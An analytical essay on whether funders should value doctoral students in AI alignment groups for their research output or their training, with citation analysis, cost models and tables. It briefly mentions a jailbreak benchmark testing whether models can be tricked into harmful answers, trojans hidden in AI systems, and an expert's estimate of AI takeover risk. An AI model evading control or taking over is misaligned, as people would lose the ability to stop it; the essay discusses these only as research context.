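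Several people replied that the discount should be much bigger. One thought there was a 30% chance that the argument was roughly right, but guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the example, that would make each of the 585 academics worth about 8% of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 92%. This person's main reason was that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people working on other problems are unlikely to solve its core problems by accident. They added that most students doing safety research at universities had supervisors without much insight into long-term alignment. Another critic objected that most academic AI research does at least as much to make systems more capable as to make them safe.

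Other replies favoured academia. One suggested that progress on fundamental questions often comes from people who are free to choose their own topics. The original argument also left out some of academia's advantages, including its many senior researchers who can train others.

This debate provides little evidence about the student share in alignment groups. In the 2020 argument, CHAI and similar university groups were counted with the dedicated community rather than academia, to avoid counting anyone twice, so its "academics" were mostly people outside the groups a student count would cover.

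In 2023, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academia's share of AI safety work would grow. Some commenters expected the new work to focus on near-term problems, because those are easier to publish on. One thought that most of it would do little to prevent extinction, but that perhaps 0.05% could be critical.

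Since then, safety research has grown quickly at the main machine learning conferences. It made up 0.3% of accepted papers at the three largest in 2019, and 8.3% in 2026 at the two held by mid-year. Most of the growth came from authors outside the dedicated safety organisations. This fits the prediction, though some of these authors work at companies.

At the same time, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes safety research moving from universities to companies and non-profits. Frontier models cost far more than a university can afford, and many researchers believe they need to join a company to work on them. Students are still interested, and a Harvard researcher told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic". Academia may therefore be producing more safety papers while losing some of the most important experiments. If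 more students run those experiments at companies, counting their internship papers separately becomes more important.

### Why citations can mislead in this field

The rapid growth of safety research makes citations hard to compare across years. The three largest machine learning conferences accepted 79 safety papers in 2021–2022 and 1,114 in 2024–2025. In the two years after its publication year, a 2023 paper could therefore be cited by about 14 times as many safety papers at these conferences as a 2020 paper could. Normalising by year helps only if papers are compared with other alignment papers from the same year, and there may be too few of these for a reliable average.

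A broad comparison group can also let one paper largely determine the students' share of citations, because a general machine learning method can attract far more citations than a narrow alignment result. Suppose a group publishes one general method with 500 citations and nine alignment papers with ten each. The general method has 85% of the group's citations, so the students' share depends mostly on whether a student worked on it.

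ETO found that AI safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But its definition of safety covers far more than alignment, so this doesn't show that alignment papers are also highly cited. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, safety articles from Berkeley averaged 84 citations, while those from the Technical University of Munich averaged about 28. Because averages differ so much between institutions, student papers should be compared with other papers from the same group.

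A database may also split a paper's citations between the preprint and the conference version, and it may miss work published only on forums such as LessWrong. Some influential work isn't a paper. In 2020, CHAI credited its doctoral student Rohin Shah with seven publications and 72 citations, but also with more than 100 issues of an alignment research newsletter with over 1,700 subscribers.

Finally, if a company uses a student's method but never describes the work publicly, citation counts won't include that use. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022.

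### Student work that companies have used

When companies describe their methods, some can be traced back to students. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without first training a separate model to predict those choices. Three doctoral students at Stanford shared first authorship of the 2023 paper that introduced it. Meta used the method to train its Llama 3 models and reported in 2024 that it needed less computing power and performed better than an alternative. The students worked in general machine learning and language research groups, so a count limited to alignment groups would miss this case.

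A second example, from CHAI, is StrongREJECT, which tests whether people can trick a language model into giving useful answers to harmful requests. OpenAI included it in the published safety evaluations of its o1 model in 2024. The first author, Alexandra Souly, had joined CHAI as an intern while studying for a master's degree in London. The last author, Sam Toyer, was a doctoral student at CHAI who worked with her there. The paper therefore counts towards the participation share but not the first-author share, even though a doctoral student was last author, a position that usually goes to the project's leader.

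## Weighing output against training in alignment groups

A funder who knows exactly how many papers a group's students wrote still has to decide what the money is for. Some people value doctoral students in alignment groups mainly for the research they do during the doctorate, and others for the research they will do afterward. Still others think the balance varies too much between projects for one description to fit a whole group.

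### The case for output

People who see students mainly as researchers argue that students do most of the hands-on work, that others use the results, and that there is little time left to influence how advanced AI turns out.

The claim about hands-on work has the best support. In the small CHAI sample, the centre's doctoral students led half of Russell's papers. Someone else might have written some of these papers if the students hadn't, but that is less likely in AI than in biology, because computer science has few postdocs who could take over a student's project.

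The claim that others use the results is shakier. Companies have adopted a few student methods, such as direct preference optimisation, but these are the successes that people remember. One researcher who left a German doctorate in AI safety argues that most academic safety papers affect nothing. The researcher says academics are too far from the companies to hear which problems are urgent, so they pick one, persuade themselves that it matters and spend years on it.

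The usual reply is that a few successes can make up for many failures, which is possible only if the successes are large. Suppose a group writes 20 papers, each taking half a researcher-year, and only one is ever useful. That paper has to be worth at least ten researcher-years to justify the whole set.

Short timelines favour output because the benefits of training come only after graduation. But someone in a hurry might do better to hire experienced engineers than to take on students. One reason to choose students is that they are cheaper. The researcher who left the doctorate concedes another, which is that a student interested in safety may take a university place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in it. A safety organisation that loses an applicant will usually hire another safety researcher, so the field gains less from each person the organisation employs.

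### The case for training

People who hold the opposite view also doubt that many student papers matter. They argue that if few do, most of a doctorate's value must come from what the student learns, provided that the skills last and the graduate stays in the field.

A researcher who took a doctorate and now recommends it to others argues that AI safety is short of research leads, who come up with research ideas, pick the best ones and decide what to do when results arrive. The researcher adds that a beginner working alone may need six months to find out that an idea is bad, but an experienced supervisor can often see it in a meeting, so a student who brings an idea every week gets far more practice at judging ideas. A review of about three years of posts on hiring in AI safety also found that the field had plenty of junior technical researchers but too few senior ones who could mentor them.

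This argument applies to only one kind of career. The same researcher thinks most AI safety roles don't require a doctorate, and that people who want to excel at running experiments will learn faster as engineers on a good team.

Critics dispute that doctorates teach good research. One wrote that many programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any job would be better preparation than a doctorate with a poor supervisor. A defender of the doctorate agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but answered that even an ordinary programme teaches habits such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting the uncertainty. People without this training or close mentoring often skip these steps. The defender also admitted that admissions committees may be choosing people who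 would have done well anyway. The same selection problem weakens most studies of doctoral training.

Nobody appears to have published the share of alignment groups' graduates who stay in the field. Five CHAI students led papers with Russell in 2022–2023. Three of them are no longer students, and all three still do research or run a research organisation. That is encouraging, but students who lead papers with a well-known professor are probably more committed than most.

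Becoming a research lead takes about five years, and the defender of the doctorate accepts that this looks unattractive if AI is likely to transform the world within five. With ten years left, a graduate would still have five to contribute. One commenter pointed out that "within ten years" differs from "in about ten years" because it includes next year. Another replied that training can still be worth the wait if it makes someone's research, say, three times as valuable.

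Both points can go into one calculation. Let *H* be the half-life of alignment research, the time after which there is an even chance that it no longer matters, and let *m* be the factor by which training multiplies the value of a person's work. If the person does nothing useful during a five-year doctorate, and retirement is far away, training is worth the wait when

*m* × 0.5^(5/*H*) > 1.

The half-life has to be longer than about 3.2 years for a threefold improvement and about 8.5 years for a 50% improvement. The disagreement is therefore as much about how much people learn as about when advanced AI will arrive.

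### Do academic standards reward the right problems?

Both cases depend on students working on problems that matter, but universities mostly judge students by their publications. Even the defender of the doctorate says it teaches people to predict whether a project will work but teaches them little about whether the result would matter for safety.

Some critics think this makes university machine learning groups a poor place to look for new approaches to the hardest alignment problems. One looked at a published list of 213 open problems and guessed that good answers to perhaps five or ten would bring real progress on the core difficulties, though many more could help a little with near-term safety. This critic argued that the pressure to publish pushes people to write up a local pattern when they should be investigating its cause. Another critic went through about a dozen professors on a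 list of academics interested in existential safety and guessed that only one or two would gladly support a student doing exploratory work. That critic wanted funders to tell students explicitly that journal and conference reviewers can't judge whether such work has succeeded.

Anyone who drops academic standards has to replace them with something. A grant-maker in the same discussion doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would help young researchers who lacked mentors or a way to tell whether their ideas were good. Publishing also gives students practice at explaining safety work to other machine learning researchers, who may then take it up. One doctoral student describes publishing as a trade in which you work on something the research community cares about and it becomes more willing to listen to you later. The student warns that you may forget this and start to believe that whatever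 gets published is important.

This dispute matters for both output and training. A student who spends five years on publishable but unimportant problems produces little useful output and may also learn to choose such problems. The number of accepted papers is therefore weak evidence of either useful output or good training.

### The case for counting both

The joint view considers output and training together because projects combine them in different proportions. A student who maintains a safety test that companies run every month is mainly producing output. A student who spends two years on a theory that fails may produce nothing anyone uses, but learn a lot about which theories are worth trying. Most projects fall between these two, because doctoral students doing safety research contribute and learn at the same time.

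A funder who counts only a project's output or only its training value can reject good projects. Suppose a project is worth 0.7 researcher-years as output and 0.6 as training, and the same money would buy 1.0 researcher-years elsewhere. Counting either benefit alone would lead the funder to reject the project, although together they are worth 1.3 researcher-years.

Counting output and training value carelessly can make a project look better than it is. If a student finishes a paper six months after graduating, a funder might count it once as output from the doctorate and again as training value in the graduate's career. Counting the graduate's whole later career as training value is a larger error.

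Sceptics of the joint view worry that it lets any group excuse any result. A group could point to its training if it published little, or to its papers if its graduates all left. The best protection is to decide what each project is for, and what would count as failure, before it starts.

### Comparing the two values

Putting both values in researcher-years, each a year's work by an experienced alignment researcher, makes it possible to add and compare them. Let *w* be the student's net output per year, after subtracting the time that others spend on supervision. Let *s* be the chance that the graduate is working in the field in any later year, *g* the extra output in each of those years because of the doctorate, and *r* the yearly discount rate, which makes later research count for less. For a doctorate of *D* years followed by *L* years of possible research,

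output value = *w* × [1/(1 + *r*) + … + 1/(1 + *r*)^*D*]

training value = *s* × *g* × [1/(1 + *r*)^(*D* + 1) + … + 1/(1 + *r*)^(*D* + *L*)].

The numbers in this illustration are assumed, not measured. A student produces 0.4 researcher-years a year for five years. After graduating, they have ten years in which they could do research, with a 50% chance of being in the field each year and a gain of 0.6 researcher-years for each year they are in it.

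| Discount rate | Output value | Training value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.51 |

Training is worth more than output at discount rates below about 5.7% and less at higher rates. At 20%, training still makes up 30% of their combined value.

The next table starts from the 5.7% rate, where training is worth exactly as much as output, and changes one assumption at a time.

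| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value → training ÷ output | Higher value → training ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from training | 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.17 | 1.2 → 2.00 |
| Discount rate | 5.7% | 0% → 1.50 | 20% → 0.42 |
| Net yearly output | 0.4 | 0.2 → 2.00 | 0.6 → 0.67 |
| Later years | 10 | 5 → 0.57 | 20 → 1.58 |
| Chance of staying | 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.60 | 0.7 → 1.40 |

The gain from training affects the answer most: going from its low value to its high value changes the answer by a factor of 12. Doubling the chance of staying would have the same effect as doubling the gain, so the gain matters more only because its plausible range is wider. At the low end, the graduate would have learned almost as much in a job, while at the high end, the doctorate turned someone who would have followed other people's plans into someone who directs a team. No study has compared similar applicants who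 did and didn't take a doctorate, so there is little basis for narrowing the range.

The formula also assumes that the doctorate doesn't change whether someone stays in the field. If it does, a funder should replace *s* × *g* with the difference between the person's expected yearly research with and without the doctorate, as in the earlier formula for training value. This correction matters most for very determined students. Suppose such a student has a 50% chance of being in the field after the doctorate and would then produce one researcher-year a year, but without the doctorate would have a 45% chance of being in the field and would produce 0.9. The difference in expected yearly research is only about 0.1, so the training value at a 5% discount rate falls from 1.82 to less than 0.6.

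### A published model of field-building

One published model estimates several of these quantities. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned it to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research, including student groups, stipends, prizes and conference workshops. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is one year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Research on adversarial robustness tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

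The model weights an hour of a doctoral student's or engineer's work at a tenth of a research scientist's, and an hour of a professor's work at ten times a scientist's. It puts the expected value of an average doctoral graduate at 0.67 scientists, after allowing for the chances that the graduate becomes a scientist, professor or engineer. It also assumes that students halfway through a doctorate are about half as productive as they will be at their peak.

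To put the programmes in context, the builders estimated the value of paying one person directly to work on trojans, which are harmful behaviours someone has hidden in an AI system.

| | Research scientist | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Length of funding | 1 year | 5 years |
| Cost | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Ability, compared with the average machine learning researcher | 10 times | 10 times |
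| Relevance of the topic, compared with adversarial robustness | 10 times | 10 times |
| Quality-adjusted research years | 84 | 8.7 |
| Quality-adjusted research years per $1 million | 170 | 35 |

The comparison that makes the student look like poor value counts only output, because the builders assumed that all benefits end when the funding does. It also depends heavily on weighting a student's hour at 0.1 of a scientist's. At a weight of 0.4, the student would produce about 140 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, not far below the scientist's figure.

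Including training would also change the result. A weight of 0.1 and half of peak productivity give a net output of about 0.05 researcher-years a year. Replacing the 0.4 in the earlier example with this figure, and changing nothing else, makes output worth 0.15 and training worth 0.51 at a 20% discount rate. Training would be worth more than output at any discount rate below about 47%. So someone who accepts the model's low weight for students' current work has a good reason to value students mainly for their training, even if they heavily discount the future.

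The model's builders treat research next year as worth 20% less than research today, so each year's delay multiplies its value by 0.8. A 20% rate in the formula above would instead multiply it by about 0.83 (1/1.2). Matching the model requires a 25% rate, which gives 1.08 for output and 0.35 for training in the main example.

The builders justify this discount by how young research fields grow. Early work attracts other researchers, so starting a topic one year sooner might leave it with 20% more researchers later, and they consider 30% plausible too. They also acknowledge that the most useful safety research may need more advanced AI systems to study, in which case later research could be worth more. The discount rate affects which programmes look best. A university student group that included doctoral students ranked first of the four student programmes at very high discount rates, because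 its older members would start research sooner, and joint last at very low ones.

When the model came out, some readers asked where the weights for different kinds of researcher and the estimates of ability had come from. One couldn't find the assumption of tenfold ability in the published parameter files. Another checked the code for a social event at a machine learning conference and was surprised that it implied a gain of about half a quality-adjusted year per attendee. The same reader noticed that one step divided by 400 attendees, although other settings implied an average of about 312.

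The model's builders call its assumptions first-pass guesses, most of them made after a moment's thought. They also found that reasonable disagreement about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated value a thousandfold. The model is therefore useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it provides no independent evidence that a doctoral student is worth a tenth of a scientist.

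### What short timelines change

Another reason to discount later alignment research is that advanced AI might make it useless. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

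This is one expert's judgement, and it covers only the near future. A funder also needs some idea of how the risk will change afterwards. The table uses the main example with no other discounting and assumes that alignment research loses all its value after a takeover.

| Yearly risk of takeover | Output value | Training value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| 10% for three years, then 2% | 1.54 | 1.88 |
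| 30% every year | 0.78 | 0.11 |

If the risk next year is 10%, whether output or training is worth more therefore depends on how the risk changes afterward. Output is worth more if the risk stays at that level, but training is worth more if it falls sharply after a few years, perhaps because governments or companies have found ways to control the technology. If the risk rises, there is almost no reason to favor training.

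These figures leave out the possibility that research lowers the risk. If work done in the next three years could prevent a takeover, its value includes everything people would do afterwards, and the case for output is stronger than it looks in the table. This argument applies only to students who can already do such work. A student who starts in 2027 and needs two years to become productive would miss most of the three years Christiano was talking about.

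### What AI researchers could do to both values

AI systems can now do some of the work that doctoral students do, and some of the work they are training for. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. They recruited 24 human experts for eight AI research tasks. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for both the experts and the models, so the test measured judgement about experiments rather than programming.

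The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also had a clear score, which alignment research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

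The doctorate's defender praised the habit of checking results against noise, which still seemed to distinguish people from models. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvements. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. But a short instruction might correct this, so the difference is a weak reason to spend five years on training.

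The models' lack of original ideas is also weaker evidence in favor of human researchers than it appears. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods.

Human researchers have a clearer advantage on larger projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI agents are better at taking a paper's obvious next steps than at going beyond it, though it had no human comparison group. *AI agents can't yet do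 open-ended AI research* also lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limits.

The evidence closest to alignment concerns the choice of projects, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Almost all the other models did little better than guessing.

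This suggests the judgement that research leads need is still valuable. But the comparison was with experienced researchers, not students or recent graduates, so it doesn't show that a doctorate provides that judgement. A student who starts now will graduate around 2031 or 2032 and will have to compete with the models available then.

The effect on the choice between output and training depends on which skills AI replaces first.

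| What AI changes | Output, 5% rate | Training, 5% rate | Output, 20% rate | Training, 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Student's net output falls to 0.1 a year | 0.43 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gain from training falls to 0.1 a year | 1.73 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Both fall to 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Human research stops being useful two years after graduation | 1.73 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

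If AI takes over coding and routine experiments but not the choice of problems, the work students now produce loses most of its value, and training becomes the main reason to fund them. The training could also suffer, because students have traditionally learned to judge ideas by carrying them out. If AI learns to choose problems well before today's students graduate, both their output and their training lose value, and a funder might do better to spend the money on computing.

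AI could also make students more valuable. A student who directs several agents might produce 0.8 researcher-years of work per year instead of 0.4. If graduates also gained twice as much from their training, the balance between output and training would stay the same. A small group short of programmers may well be the first to see this increase in value. The evidence so far is consistent with AI replacing routine experimental work before it replaces choosing problems. This slightly favours training over output for students who get real practice at choosing problems.

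### Rules for a funder

A funder can't observe most of these quantities directly, but good records would narrow the range for each project.

| When | What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | Who would do the work without this student, and when | Net output |
| Before the project | Who is likely to use the result, and for what | Net output |
| Before the doctorate | The student's other offers, including research jobs | Gain from training |
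| During the project | Time spent on supervision, and which parts AI systems did | Net output |
| During the project | Who chose the question and decided what to try next | Gain from training |
| Two years after the project | Whether the expected users, or anyone else, used the result | Net output |
| Three to five years after graduation | Whether the graduate still works on alignment, and what they have led without the old group | Chance of staying and gain from training |

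Groups could also pool their records on applicants they nearly admitted, which would allow the comparison around an admission cut-off described earlier.

The group then estimates what else the same money would buy. Suppose it would pay for 1.5 discounted researcher-years from research engineers. In the main example, at a 20% discount rate, output is worth 1.20 and training 0.51. Neither would justify the grant alone, but together they are worth about 1.7, which is more than 1.5. At a 5% rate, either would justify the grant alone.

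A group can reasonably call a project mainly output if the research would be worth doing even if the student left the field on graduation day. The group should be able to point to a likely user, a deadline, and a good reason to think nobody else would produce the result in time, not just a list of accepted papers.

A funder should call a project mainly training only if it can say what the student will learn that a job or a shorter programme wouldn't teach. The student should also make more of the decisions each year, and the group's earlier graduates should have gone on to lead alignment research. A project in which the student spends five years carrying out the supervisor's plans is not mainly training, even if it produces good papers.

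The joint label is right when a project needs both its output and its training value to justify its cost. The funder should then write down an estimate of each at the start and count every later paper under only one. A simple rule is to count work begun during the doctorate as output, and work begun afterwards as training value only to the extent that the doctorate made it possible.

Funders should review these estimates every year, even though a doctorate lasts about five. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI systems' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. If a review finds that AI can now do most of a project, the funder shouldn't withdraw the student's support halfway through. It would be better to let the student move to a harder question and use the new estimate when deciding whether to fund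 the next student.
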